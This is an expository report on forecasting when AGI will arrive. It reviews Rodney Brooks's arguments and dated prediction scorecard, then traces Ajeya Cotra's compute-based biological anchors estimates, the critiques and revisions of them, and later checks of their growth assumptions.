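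Brooks can reach a later date only by claiming that driving is a *very* low bar, and it is hard to know how low it is. Another reader described a teenager on his first drive alone. He brakes when a football rolls into the road, because a child may run after it, but drives on when a snowball rolls out of a garden where children are building snowmen, because no child will chase a snowball. If cars need this kind of common sense, a car that can drive anywhere will already have much of what AGI requires, and AGI might follow within a few years. If cars can do without it, AGI could be much further off. Brooks wasn't sure whether level 5 required full AGI. His argument places AGI after self-driving but gives no way to estimate how long after.

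Brooks gave broader reasons for expecting a long wait in his 2017 essay. He wrote that AGI is possible in principle, but that humans may not be smart enough to work out how to build it. In his view, AGI research had been stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense for at least fifty years. He gave two examples of how far there was to go. No program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student can after a month of a first programming course. The second example was the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, compared with about 100 billion in a human brain. Biologists had known how the worm's neurons connect for about thirty years, but a project to simulate the worm was not halfway done.

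Brooks came closest to giving a date in the essay when, discussing the worm, he advised anyone who hoped to be uploaded into a brain simulation to put off dying "for another couple of centuries". Two centuries from 2017 is 2217, close to the answer he gave Ford a year later. But he was joking, and the remark concerned only Kurzweil's route to AGI, copying brains. Language models have since passed the other measure, since they can explain a page of code better than most beginners.

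The "deadly sins" are seven habits of thought that, according to Brooks, make people expect AI too soon or fear it too much. One of them is to treat future technology as magic. If Isaac Newton had been shown an iPhone, he could not have worked out its limits and might have supposed that it never needed charging or could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people who argue about AGI are in much the same position, and so they credit it with unlimited power. The first sin on his list comes from Roy Amara, a futurist who observed that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Brooks thought both were true of AI. He expected its long-term effects to exceed most people's expectations and disagreed mainly about how long they would take to arrive.

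### Performance and competence

The error that matters most for AGI dates is mistaking performance for competence. When a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, listeners rightly assume that she also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one, and whether a three-month-old can play. *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, the version of the essay printed in MIT Technology Review, points out that an image-labelling program could produce the same caption without being able to answer any of these questions. Words such as "learning" encourage the mistake, because people who read that a machine learned something imagine it learning as a person would. In 2017, though, researchers had to prepare special data and code for each new thing that a machine learned.

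Brooks was right about the image-labelling programs of 2017, but current AI models can look at his example photograph and answer all of his questions about Frisbees. His warning still applies, because a model may pass a law exam and make mistakes that no lawyer with the same marks would make. The technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) put this error first among the four of Brooks's seven errors that he considered particularly relevant to current claims about AI.

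The warning is a better reason to doubt early dates than to believe late ones. A forecaster who realises that she has read too much into a chess victory or an exam result should be less confident in an early date. But she has learned nothing about whether AGI will take 50 years or 250, so she should spread her probability over a wider range of years.

### Exponentials and isolated events

Brooks's complaint about exponential trends draws on his own experience of raising money for MIT's laboratory in the early 2000s. To show sponsors how quickly things were changing, he used the amount of music storage in an iPod that cost $400 or less. It was 10 gigabytes in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. At one doubling a year, the figure for 2017 would have been

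160 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 160,000 gigabytes

The best iPhone of 2017 had 256 gigabytes and cost much more than $400, so the extrapolation was more than 600 times too high. According to MIT Technology Review, the trend stopped once the device could hold any reasonable person's music, apps, photos and videos. Exponential trends can also stop at a physical limit, and Brooks thought the shrinking of components on silicon chips was reaching one.

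The iPod shows why forecasters should ask what drives a trend before extending it, but it is a poor guide to AI. Storage in music players stopped growing because customers had enough. Companies seem unlikely to stop wanting more capable AI for that reason, since a system that can do one kind of work leaves other kinds to automate. Rising costs or a shortage of chips or electricity would more plausibly end AI's trends.

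Brooks's stronger objection was that AI in 2017 had no trend of this kind to extend. Its sudden improvement came from deep learning, which he called an isolated event, thirty years in the making. More such events might come, but no law determines how often. In the comments on his 2019 post, Brooks contrasted AGI enthusiasts, who in his view had no plan, with Geoffrey Hinton, who had pursued one coherent idea about neural networks for decades until it worked. Thousands of other researchers had worked just as hard on ideas that failed, and nobody could have predicted which ideas would succeed.

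If nobody can predict which research will succeed, that counts against late dates as much as early ones. Suppose AGI needs six more advances the size of deep learning, each taking thirty years and starting only when the one before is finished. Counting from 2018, the work would end in 2198, about when Brooks told Ford to expect AGI. Nine advances would take until about 2290. But if AGI needs only one, or if researchers can work on all six at once, it would take thirty years. Brooks never said how many advances he had in mind, and if research is that unpredictable, he cannot know that the number is large.

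Brooks partly conceded that his pessimism might be misplaced. The essay quotes the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Brooks said he should probably be wary of this law himself.

### Slow deployment

The last of the seven errors is to assume that new technology spreads as quickly as new software. A company can update its website's code every hour at almost no cost, but physical equipment stays in use for decades. The US Air Force expected to keep flying B-52 bombers built by 1962 until at least 2040. Factories still ran on a type of controller introduced in 1968, and a major manufacturer of these controllers told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. He therefore ridiculed a news story's claim that robots would cut the number of grounds and maintenance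 workers in the United States from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. In 2017 no robots were doing those jobs, and he knew of no realistic demonstration that they could.

These examples are good evidence about when AI will change most people's work, but they have little bearing on when AGI will first exist. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* later separated stages that people often confuse. The first stage, from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, takes ten to twenty years and sometimes much longer. Ford had asked when human-level AI might be achieved, and a laboratory could achieve it decades before the average factory replaced its controllers.

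## How Brooks's dated predictions have turned out

Nobody can yet test Brooks's dates for AGI, but he has also made many predictions with earlier dates. His list *My Dated Predictions*, published on 1 January 2018, covers self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel, with dates running to 2050. It begins with the last of the seven forecasting errors he had identified, underestimating how long a new technology takes to spread. He promised to review the list every 1 January through 2050.

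Brooks (2020) explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that he wanted to calm a public that feared truck drivers were about to lose their jobs and hoped a haven on Mars was about to take shape. In his yearly reviews, he colours a date green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. He considered adding a pale blue for "no earlier than" (NET) dates that had turned green years before but whose events still had not happened.

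### Mouse, dog and six-year-old

The list has no date for AGI. Three entries come closest:

- an AI system "with an ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse, NET 2030
- a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, NET 2048
- a robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people's existence as a six-year-old understands it, not in his lifetime (NIML), meaning not before 2050

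Brooks uses "an ongoing existence" to mean that no day repeats another, whereas he thought every day was a repeat for the AI systems of 2018. He wrote that he would need a new blog post to explain the mouse entry. The dog entry is easier to grade because it depends only on how the robot seems, which a dog owner could judge. The six-year-old entry requires a "real idea". A chatbot can already explain what a person in a story probably believes or wants, but someone who regards this as mere performance would not accept any conversation as proof.

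These dates are limits, not best guesses. Half a year earlier, Brooks had given IEEE Spectrum a later range for dog-level machines, equivalent to 2067 to 2117, but those machines also had to be as conscious as dogs. That requirement may explain some of the difference from 2048, but probably not all of it.

If all three predictions hold, they will provide little evidence about the year 2300, because AGI could still arrive in 2055. A failure would be more informative. For example, a robot that matched a dog in 2035 would be 13 years ahead of Brooks's limit for a task he considers far easier than AGI.

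### The scores after eight years

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), Brooks reviewed the first eight of the 32 years his predictions cover. He thought they had held up pretty well but that he had been a little too optimistic. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027, and some readers called him a pessimist. Electric cars made up less than 8.5% of sales in 2025.

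Brooks says he nearly made a wrong prediction about the price of Bitcoin. It had passed $14,000 the day before he published his list, which seemed insane to him. He almost predicted when it would fall to $200, but left that out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised him. It had flown 46 times in the eight years before his list and had reached 582 launches by January 2026, a growth rate he puts at 38% a year.

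Neither case affected his score, because he had made no prediction about either. He was sensible to stay out of a field he didn't understand, but a list like this measures a forecaster's accuracy only on the questions he chose to answer. Falcon 9 is also an awkward example for someone who warns against extending exponential trends, because it is a complicated physical machine that followed one for eight years.

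In mid-2026 Brooks settled seven more predictions ahead of time. Six were NET dates that he could safely mark as correct. Two of these, both NET 2028, were for a robot that helps old people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, and a robot that carries a parcel from a van to the inside of the front door. The seventh prediction, that tourists would be flying to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, failed when the rocket company Blue Origin paused its tourist flights for two years. Nineteen predictions remain open, five of them NIML and none dated before 2030.

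### Driverless taxis

Brooks's predictions about driverless taxis are the best test of his views, because he gave separate dates for several stages and companies have since put such taxis on the road.

| Driverless taxi service in the United States | Brooks's date |
|---|---|
| One major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and time of day | NET 2021 |
| 10 major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | NET 2025 |
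| 50 of the 100 biggest cities | NET 2028 |
| One major city, from any address to any other within a limited area | NET 2032 |
| Every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 |

By the end of 2024 Waymo was carrying passengers around San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. Brooks conceded that the service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest, and that it had come eight years early. He put the prediction in a new category, "hemming and hawing", instead of marking it wrong. The category is for things that seem to have arrived but are not what companies had promised. Companies had promised cars that drive themselves, but Waymo's cars have human helpers.

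Brooks counts three groups of workers who support driverless cars. Customer agents answer passengers' calls. Remote staff give a stuck car instructions, such as telling it to turn left because the right turn is blocked, but do not steer it. Gig workers earn about $20 to go to a car and do things like shut a door that a passenger left open.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much Waymo's cars relied on remote staff. The cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that replies were delayed and waiting cars added to the congestion.

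Critics accuse Brooks of changing the rules to save his score. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a thread that calvinfo started on the forum Hacker News, one reader called this "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles between disengagements in California in 2024. Another reader, who claimed to have worked on such systems, replied that a disengagement means a return to full manual control, so remote advice does not count. The critic accepted this and agreed that a car needing help every five or ten minutes would not be self-driving.

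Brooks had stated the rule before he applied it to San Francisco. In January 2019 he wrote that a truly driverless taxi has no human driver in it "or even operating it remotely". A year later he refused to count Waymo's new service in Chandler, Arizona, partly because remote staff monitored every ride. He never said how much remote help would be too much, so the grade depends on where that limit is set as well as on how often staff intervene. He has cited reports of one intervention every mile or two, while a commenter in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), an earlier Hacker News thread, had heard that it was more than 100 miles. The companies do not publish the figure.

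Brooks also objects that Waymo does not really go to any address, because it has let him out half a block from home in the rain. This shortfall seems small, and a neutral judge would probably mark his prediction that no such service would arrive before 2032 as mostly wrong.

In 2026 Brooks relaxed his rule for the 50-city prediction, allowing remote operators but not safety drivers. Waymo served three major cities at the end of 2024 and five at the end of 2025, and it plans to reach ten in 2026. It would have to grow fivefold from there in 2027 to prove him wrong. If it keeps doubling each year, it will serve 20 cities at the end of 2027 and 40 at the end of 2028, and it will pass 50 during 2029, so Brooks's date may be a good estimate as well as a safe one.

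However, Brooks lost nothing by making the concession, because he expects to be right about the 50 cities under either rule. Under the relaxed rule, the 2032 prediction could have failed by eight years, but he has not applied the rule there. He seems to regard that prediction as settled, since his count of open predictions is correct only if it is excluded.

Brooks expected taxis with fixed stops to reach 50 cities before a single city had a service between any two addresses. Waymo instead offered something close to door-to-door travel while it was still in a handful of cities. Brooks underestimated how well the cars would drive but was about right on how slowly they would spread. Even so, he did far better than the car industry. Of 20 forecasts by executives about self-driving cars that he copied from a web page in 2017, 18 had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had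 come true.

### The conversational agent

Brooks also predicted a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than (NET) 2023. He dated "deployed systems" "2025", without marking the date NET or BY.

In January 2024 he thought ChatGPT had fulfilled half of this, because people could talk to it aloud and it did not fall into recognizable patterns. But its only changing memory was the text of the conversation so far, which he calls the token buffer. Two years later he still saw no long-term context and concluded that he had been too optimistic. He now thinks a language model would need an episodic memory (a record of particular events) and probably continuous updates to the model itself.

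This grade may be too harsh. Since 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations, which is a kind of long-term context in a widely used product. Brooks wants an agent that talks as if it understands human emotions and expectations, but he did not ask for that in 2018. His critics think he adds conditions to protect his score, but this one lowered it. He seems to judge machines strictly whether or not it helps his score, so he will probably be among the last to agree that AGI has arrived.

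### The next big thing

In 2018 Brooks expected a "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and said researchers would already have published papers about it. He now counts large language models (LLMs) as that thing. They became famous with ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and "Attention Is All You Need", the main paper behind them, appeared in June 2017.

Brooks admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea that the next big thing would be language models. At the start of 2023, with ChatGPT already in the news, he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. A more basic problem with the grade is that language models are a form of deep learning. Brooks himself describes them as built on deep neural networks with many more layers. The prediction came true only if "beyond" means "after". Someone who moved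 money out of deep learning in 2018 because of it would have made a bad mistake.

Brooks's undated remarks about language models have done worse. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots* quotes him as saying in January 2023 that they "may find a niche" but are not the foundation of general intelligence, and that their novelty would wear off. A year later, Hiltzik's *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported his warning that another AI winter, a collapse in interest and funding, might come soon. In January 2026 he described the craziest hype he had seen in fifty years and praised the rapid progress of coding assistants. The remark about general intelligence may still prove right. The winter had not come after two years, but he had said only that it might, and he had given no date.

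### Why the list is hard to fail

Brooks's tables contain 53 dates, of which 36 are NET ("no earlier than") and six are NIML ("not in my lifetime"). These 42 (79%) can fail only if something happens too early. Someone who assumed that nothing would ever change would also have got nearly all of them right.

Brooks's "no earlier than" (NET) predictions are still informative when other people expect the event sooner. In 2017, car executives were promising self-driving cars within a few years. Brooks publicly contradicted them and was right. His list also gives him some credit against the 37% of respondents at the 2018 conference who expected human-level AI within five to ten years, since the first five years passed without it. The list provides almost no evidence against someone who expects AGI in 2035.

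The ten BY dates are riskier for someone who expects slow progress. Brooks has settled eight of them, and at least two failed. One was for weekly tourist flights. The other was that two American companies would have launched people into orbit by 2022. SpaceX did so in 2020, but Boeing's first crewed launch came in June 2024, about eighteen months after the deadline. In both cases Brooks expected faster progress than occurred, so he does not always bet on delay. Both failures were about rockets, however. None of his BY dates in AI has clearly failed, and several of them concerned only what researchers or journalists would say.

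Brooks also grades his own predictions. A commenter in the 2025 thread advised anyone who wants a credible scorecard to put the questions on an independent forecasting site. Brooks publishes his original wording with every grade, so readers can check his grades, and some have. In January 2026 he judged that no laboratory had shown a robot able to get around a cluttered home. He excluded small four-legged robots because they were unsafe near children and could only scramble. A reader objected that the 2018 entry mentioned neither condition. Others replied that such robots charge over clutter rather than navigate around it, which is a better reason to exclude them than the one Brooks gave.

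Brooks says that he has never changed the original text, but his later copies differ from it or from each other in at least one place. His 2020 copy predicts the first taxi service no earlier than 2022, while the 2025 and 2026 copies say no earlier than 2021. The grade is the same either way, because Brooks does not accept that any such service existed by then.

### Five predictions for 2036

Brooks made a new set of predictions in the spring of 2025, published as *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, and will track them until 1 January 2036. He predicts that language models that can explain which data led to which outputs will be "key" to deployments that are not annoying, dangerous or stupid. He also expects companies to build mechanisms that box the models in, and to compete mainly on those mechanisms.

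His reason is that a language model produces likely next words, whether or not they are true. When he first used ChatGPT, to adapt a program to a new Apple chip, it gave him detailed instructions for calling functions that did not exist. In his first review of the prediction, in January 2026, he noted that Google's Gemini now links to its sources, that specialised coding assistants had improved quickly, and that San Francisco's buses carried a company's advertisements for AI guardrails.

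These are signs of demand for more reliable models, but they hardly test the prediction. Readers can use a link to check a claim, but it doesn't necessarily identify the training data that produced the claim. Brooks also set no threshold for "key", so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

His prediction about robots is clearer and bears more directly on AGI. He expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. His definition of AGI requires it to do physical work, so if he is right, it will not be in use by 2036. Forecasters who count only cognitive work could accept this prediction and still expect AGI in 2030.

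### From deployment to a date for AGI

Brooks says his 2018 predictions were about how fast research ideas mature, hype spreads, companies deploy technology and the economy changes. In his latest blog post, of 1 August 2026, he treats these as four separate time scales. He writes that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely and hardware takes longer, and that reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of use at scale. He heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. Waymo now has permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which he considers tiny compared with the number of cars there.

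Most of his correct predictions were about deployment, so they are stronger evidence for his doubt that AI will soon replace most workers than for his AGI dates. His record on research is short and mixed. He correctly predicted when the next big thing in AI would come but not what it would be, and he was surprised by how fluent machines became. Of his taxi predictions, the closest to a research result was a car that can find its way between most addresses in a city, which came years before he expected.

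A reader of the August post asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps from 20 to 50 years down to ten, especially with generative AI. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made about every technology in his examples. Given that history, anyone who claims an exception bears the burden of proof, but the history can't rule exceptions out. The same reasoning would probably have led Brooks in 2018 to dismiss a forecast that Falcon 9 launches would grow by 38% a year until 2026.

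## Estimates from the computing power needed to train AGI

In 2017 Brooks thought AI had no steady trend that forecasters could extend, but by 2020 some researchers believed they had one. Language models improved steadily as developers trained them with more computing power, and data on the falling price of computing was publicly available. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that Open Philanthropy asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra adapted the hardware argument that Moravec and Kurzweil had used to estimate when a computer could run something like a brain, and estimated when somebody could afford to train one.

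Cotra released *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) in September 2020 and asked readers not to share its main graphs on social media, because many of the numbers were still changing. The draft, which became known as the biological anchors report, forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI", a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra described this change as economic growth ten times faster than today's, with the economy doubling every two and a half years. She pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, so her target is close to the definitions of AGI that leave out physical work.

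### From the brain to a training run

Cotra's method has five steps:

1. Estimate how many operations per second the human brain performs.
2. Derive from this several possible amounts of computation for training a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
3. Give each amount a weight according to how plausible it is.
4. Project how much computation the largest AI project could afford in each future year.
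5. For each year, add up the probability that the affordable amount is enough.

Cotra's central estimate for the brain was about 10¹⁵ operations per second, between Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶. The second step is much harder, because nobody knows what it would mean to count the computation that "trained" a brain, so Cotra used six interpretations, which she called anchors. The table gives their medians and weights, taken from *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

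| Anchor | Training requires about as much computation as | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | a brain-sized network needs to learn tasks of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes needs | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | a brain-sized network needs to learn tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
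| Neural network, long tasks | a brain-sized network needs to learn tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

FLOP are arithmetic operations, and parameters are the numbers that training adjusts inside a network. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of her probability to the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

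The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's speed, about 10¹⁵ operations per second, by 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, which gives some 10²⁴ operations. Cotra raised this figure a great deal because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The unadjusted figure would also have implied that some existing systems, such as the game-playing program AlphaStar, had roughly enough computation to transform the world, which they plainly had not done.

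For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. At roughly 10⁴ operations per second for each worm, over some 10¹⁶ seconds (several hundred million years), the total is

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

The neural network anchors, which together carry 65% of the weight, ask instead what it would take to train a network that does about as much computation as a brain:

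training computation = operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

The number of examples comes from measurements of how much data networks of different sizes need. The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is very short for a model that predicts the next word, but it might be months for a model that learns to run a company, which would need trillions of such examples. Cotra considered horizon length her largest source of uncertainty and gave it a range of one second to one billion seconds.

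The genome anchor has far fewer parameters to train, since the human genome contains less than a billion bytes. But it treats training as something like evolution, where each example is a life lasting years, so the total computing power required is still high.

For example, suppose a company can afford 3 × 10³⁴ operations. This exceeds the medians of the lifetime, short-task and genome anchors, whose weights total 30%. It equals the median of the medium-task anchor, so half of that anchor's 30% weight counts too. If we ignore the spread around the other medians, adding these weights gives about a 45% chance that the company can train a transformative model.

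### What a project could afford

Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, but never exceed 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She based this ceiling on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

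Together these assumptions gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. The forecast is conditional because she did not try to model events outside the field, such as regulation, that might halt research.

A simplified example shows how sensitive such dates are to growth. Forecasters combine hardware and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for how much better algorithms use each operation. Suppose the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, computing power for such runs grows fivefold a year, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year, and the wait for a model that needs 10³⁰ operations with today's algorithms is

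ln(10³⁰ ÷ (5 × 10²⁶)) ÷ ln 15 = ln 2,000 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 2.8 years

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait for 10³⁰ | Wait for 10³⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 15-fold (computing 5-fold, algorithms 3-fold) | 2.8 years | 6.2 years |
| 3-fold (algorithms only) | 6.9 years | 15.3 years |
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025) | 8.3 years | 18.3 years |

With fast growth, a requirement ten thousand times larger delays AGI by less than three and a half years, compared with ten years at Cotra's slower rate. Kurzweil had likewise argued that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power would make little difference to his date. But if the first run cost half a billion dollars and computing prices fell as Cotra assumed, sustaining fast growth would require spending to rise almost fourfold every year, passing 1% of American GDP, roughly $300 billion, in about five years. If spending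 stopped rising there while algorithms kept improving, the wait for 10³⁴ would be about seven and a half years.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The most hostile response came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021), he argued that facts about the brain are almost useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. He wrote the essay as an imaginary conversation with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy, each of whom replaces the previous one's biology-based figure with a new one.

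Yudkowsky split the problem into three parts: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires for any given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third. An error in any of the three is enough to make the forecast date wrong.

He supported this with an analogy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI becomes possible once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines and brains use energy in very different ways, and he saw no reason to think they use computation more similarly. He thought Cotra's comparison would seem as absurd as the one about watts if people knew as much about how machines and brains use computation as they do about how they use energy.

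Yudkowsky also argued that a calculation based on today's method will tend to overestimate the computing power needed, because knowledge accumulates and researchers look for the least demanding method available. If AGI arrived as late as 2040, he expected its builders to get there "via some route that you don't know how to take". Cotra had allowed for better algorithms, but he thought her rate of improvement absurdly low. She assumed that the required computation would halve every two to three years, which would make algorithms only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. He did not believe that someone with the methods of 2006 and 50 times as much computing power could have matched everything deep learning had achieved by 2021, as her assumption implied.

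Finally, he brought up Platt's law, the half-serious rule that every forecast puts AI thirty years away, as the 2020 report did with its median of 2050.

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied later that month that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a pinpoint prediction. He argued that training one enormous network is an expensive, brute-force route to AGI, and that by the time a company can afford it, somebody will probably have built AGI by that route or a cheaper one. The calculation therefore gives a soft upper limit on the date, which would still hold if a new method brought AGI earlier. Cotra had made much the same argument in the report. She expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, when safety testing or a lack of data might delay it, and to understate the chance in the distant future, when researchers would probably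 have found another path.

Karnofsky was less impressed by Platt's law, which he thought past forecasts fitted only loosely. His own median after reading the report was forty years away. He also defended Moravec, who in 1988 had predicted AGI for about 2010. If AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, a date of 2010 to 2020 was a good forecast by the standards of 1988, when most people weren't expecting AGI at all. It would also have been reasonable for many years to say that AGI was "a few decades" away.

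The argument about an upper limit holds only if the brute-force route works, and Yudkowsky thought it probably did not. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something not too different from GPT-3 could well succeed, given enough computing power and decades of further work. So far the evidence favours Karnofsky, since later models built on the same basic design have gone well beyond GPT-4. However, their developers also added new kinds of training, so the gains can't all be credited to computing power.

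If the calculation gives an upper limit, as Karnofsky's defence implies, 2050 is closer to a date by which AGI should have arrived than to a median, and a forecaster's own median should be earlier. Cotra still treated her result as a rough central estimate because she thought the reasons to expect delay and the reasons to expect a shortcut roughly balanced. That was her judgement, and no evidence about the brain or chip prices supports it.

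### Cotra's revision to 2040

By August 2022 Cotra had moved her median forward by ten years. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier she had given 2036 only 15%. She worked out how strong the new evidence would have to be to justify that change:

(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 3

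The evidence she had seen since 2020 therefore had to be about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not.

Her most important reason was that she had come to think a model could transform the world by automating AI research alone, rather than nearly all scientific work. If researchers were ten years away from an AI scientist and then obtained AI systems that made their work ten times faster, they would finish in one year. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and AI research also seemed easier to learn from short tasks. Programmers can test their code quickly, and the internet has a great deal of code to learn from.

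This also changed her view of horizon length. She had expected that a transformative model would need to pick up unfamiliar skills quickly, and she thought it could learn to do this only from very long examples. She had seen little evidence in two years that such training was getting cheaper. But a model that speeds up AI research might not need that ability, so she now thought it more likely that enlarging existing language models would be nearly enough.

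Other reasons were more empirical. Deep learning had kept improving with scale rather than stalling, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected. Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At her assumed growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, that error alone equalled about two and a half years of growth. In favour of a later date, she was surprised that companies had not found more commercial uses for language models, though she was writing nearly four months before the release of ChatGPT.

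Readers challenged several of these steps. One doubted that a shortage of human researchers was limiting AI progress, because many recent benchmark records had come from familiar techniques and enormous amounts of computing, and automated researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to run. If so, making researchers ten times faster would speed up progress by much less than a factor of ten.

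A 2022 result known as Chinchilla showed that developers could get better models from the same computation by using smaller networks and more data. Cotra took this as a reason for slightly later dates, because she had set the size of the network by comparison with the brain, and a network of that size would now need more data. A reader objected that a more efficient way to train models should bring AGI nearer. The objection seems right unless AGI requires a network about as large as a brain, which Yudkowsky had doubted.

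### Models that feed back, and models without a brain

Cotra had extended trends in hardware and algorithms as if AI had no effect on them. In January 2023 Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, published a model that includes this effect. In his model, AI gradually takes over parts of the research that improves chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster. Developers can then train better AI, which takes over more of the research. This is a mathematical version of recursive self-improvement. Davidson's model moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective that Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. The difference is only ten years because most of the wait comes before AI is good enough at research for the feedback to do much.

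In the same year Epoch AI proposed what it called the direct approach, which does without the brain. It starts from scaling laws, formulas fitted to past models that predict how closely a model with a given amount of training will imitate human text. The better the imitation, the more text a judge has to read before telling the model's work from a person's. If each word favours the right answer by about 1% on average, an ideal judge reaches odds of 100 to 1 after

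ln 100 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 460 words

If training reduces the difference to a tenth of that, the judge needs 4,600 words, roughly the length of a short scientific paper. A model that can write whole papers indistinguishable from a scientist's can presumably do much of the scientist's intellectual work, so the forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train one.

This method uses a measured curve instead of an analogy, but the forecaster must extend the curve far beyond any existing model and decide how long a text is long enough. The result is an upper limit, since a machine could do excellent research in a style that nobody would mistake for a person's. A more serious doubt is that a model might write a convincing paper without being able to do the experiments in it.

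### How the growth assumptions turned out

Researchers can now check the growth rates, but not yet how much computation AGI requires. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with data and projections from Epoch AI. Alexander reports the comparison in his retrospective and notes that most of it applies to Cotra too.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson, roughly | Epoch's figures |
|---|---|---|
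| Computing power used in the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The 2.8 is the total of 3.6 divided by 1.3. The total is higher than the 2.5-fold growth Cotra assumed after 2025, presumably because she expected spending to rise faster before then.)

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of computing, which is impressive for forecasts made before the boom in data centres. They left out the growing length of training runs, which explains some of the remaining difference. Their large error was in how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in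 seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a task nobody has yet achieved.

Her caution was reasonable, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Threefold growth a year means a halving about every seven and a half months, so even the study's unadjusted figure would have been too slow. Alexander argues, based on later research, that measured progress depends heavily on the task. By 2019 researchers had already found most of the easy savings on the old image test, while the hardest tasks still left plenty of room for improvement. Yudkowsky's doubts about the methods of 2006 had pointed to the same weakness. He took it as a reason to abandon the calculation, but correcting the number would have been enough to change the date.

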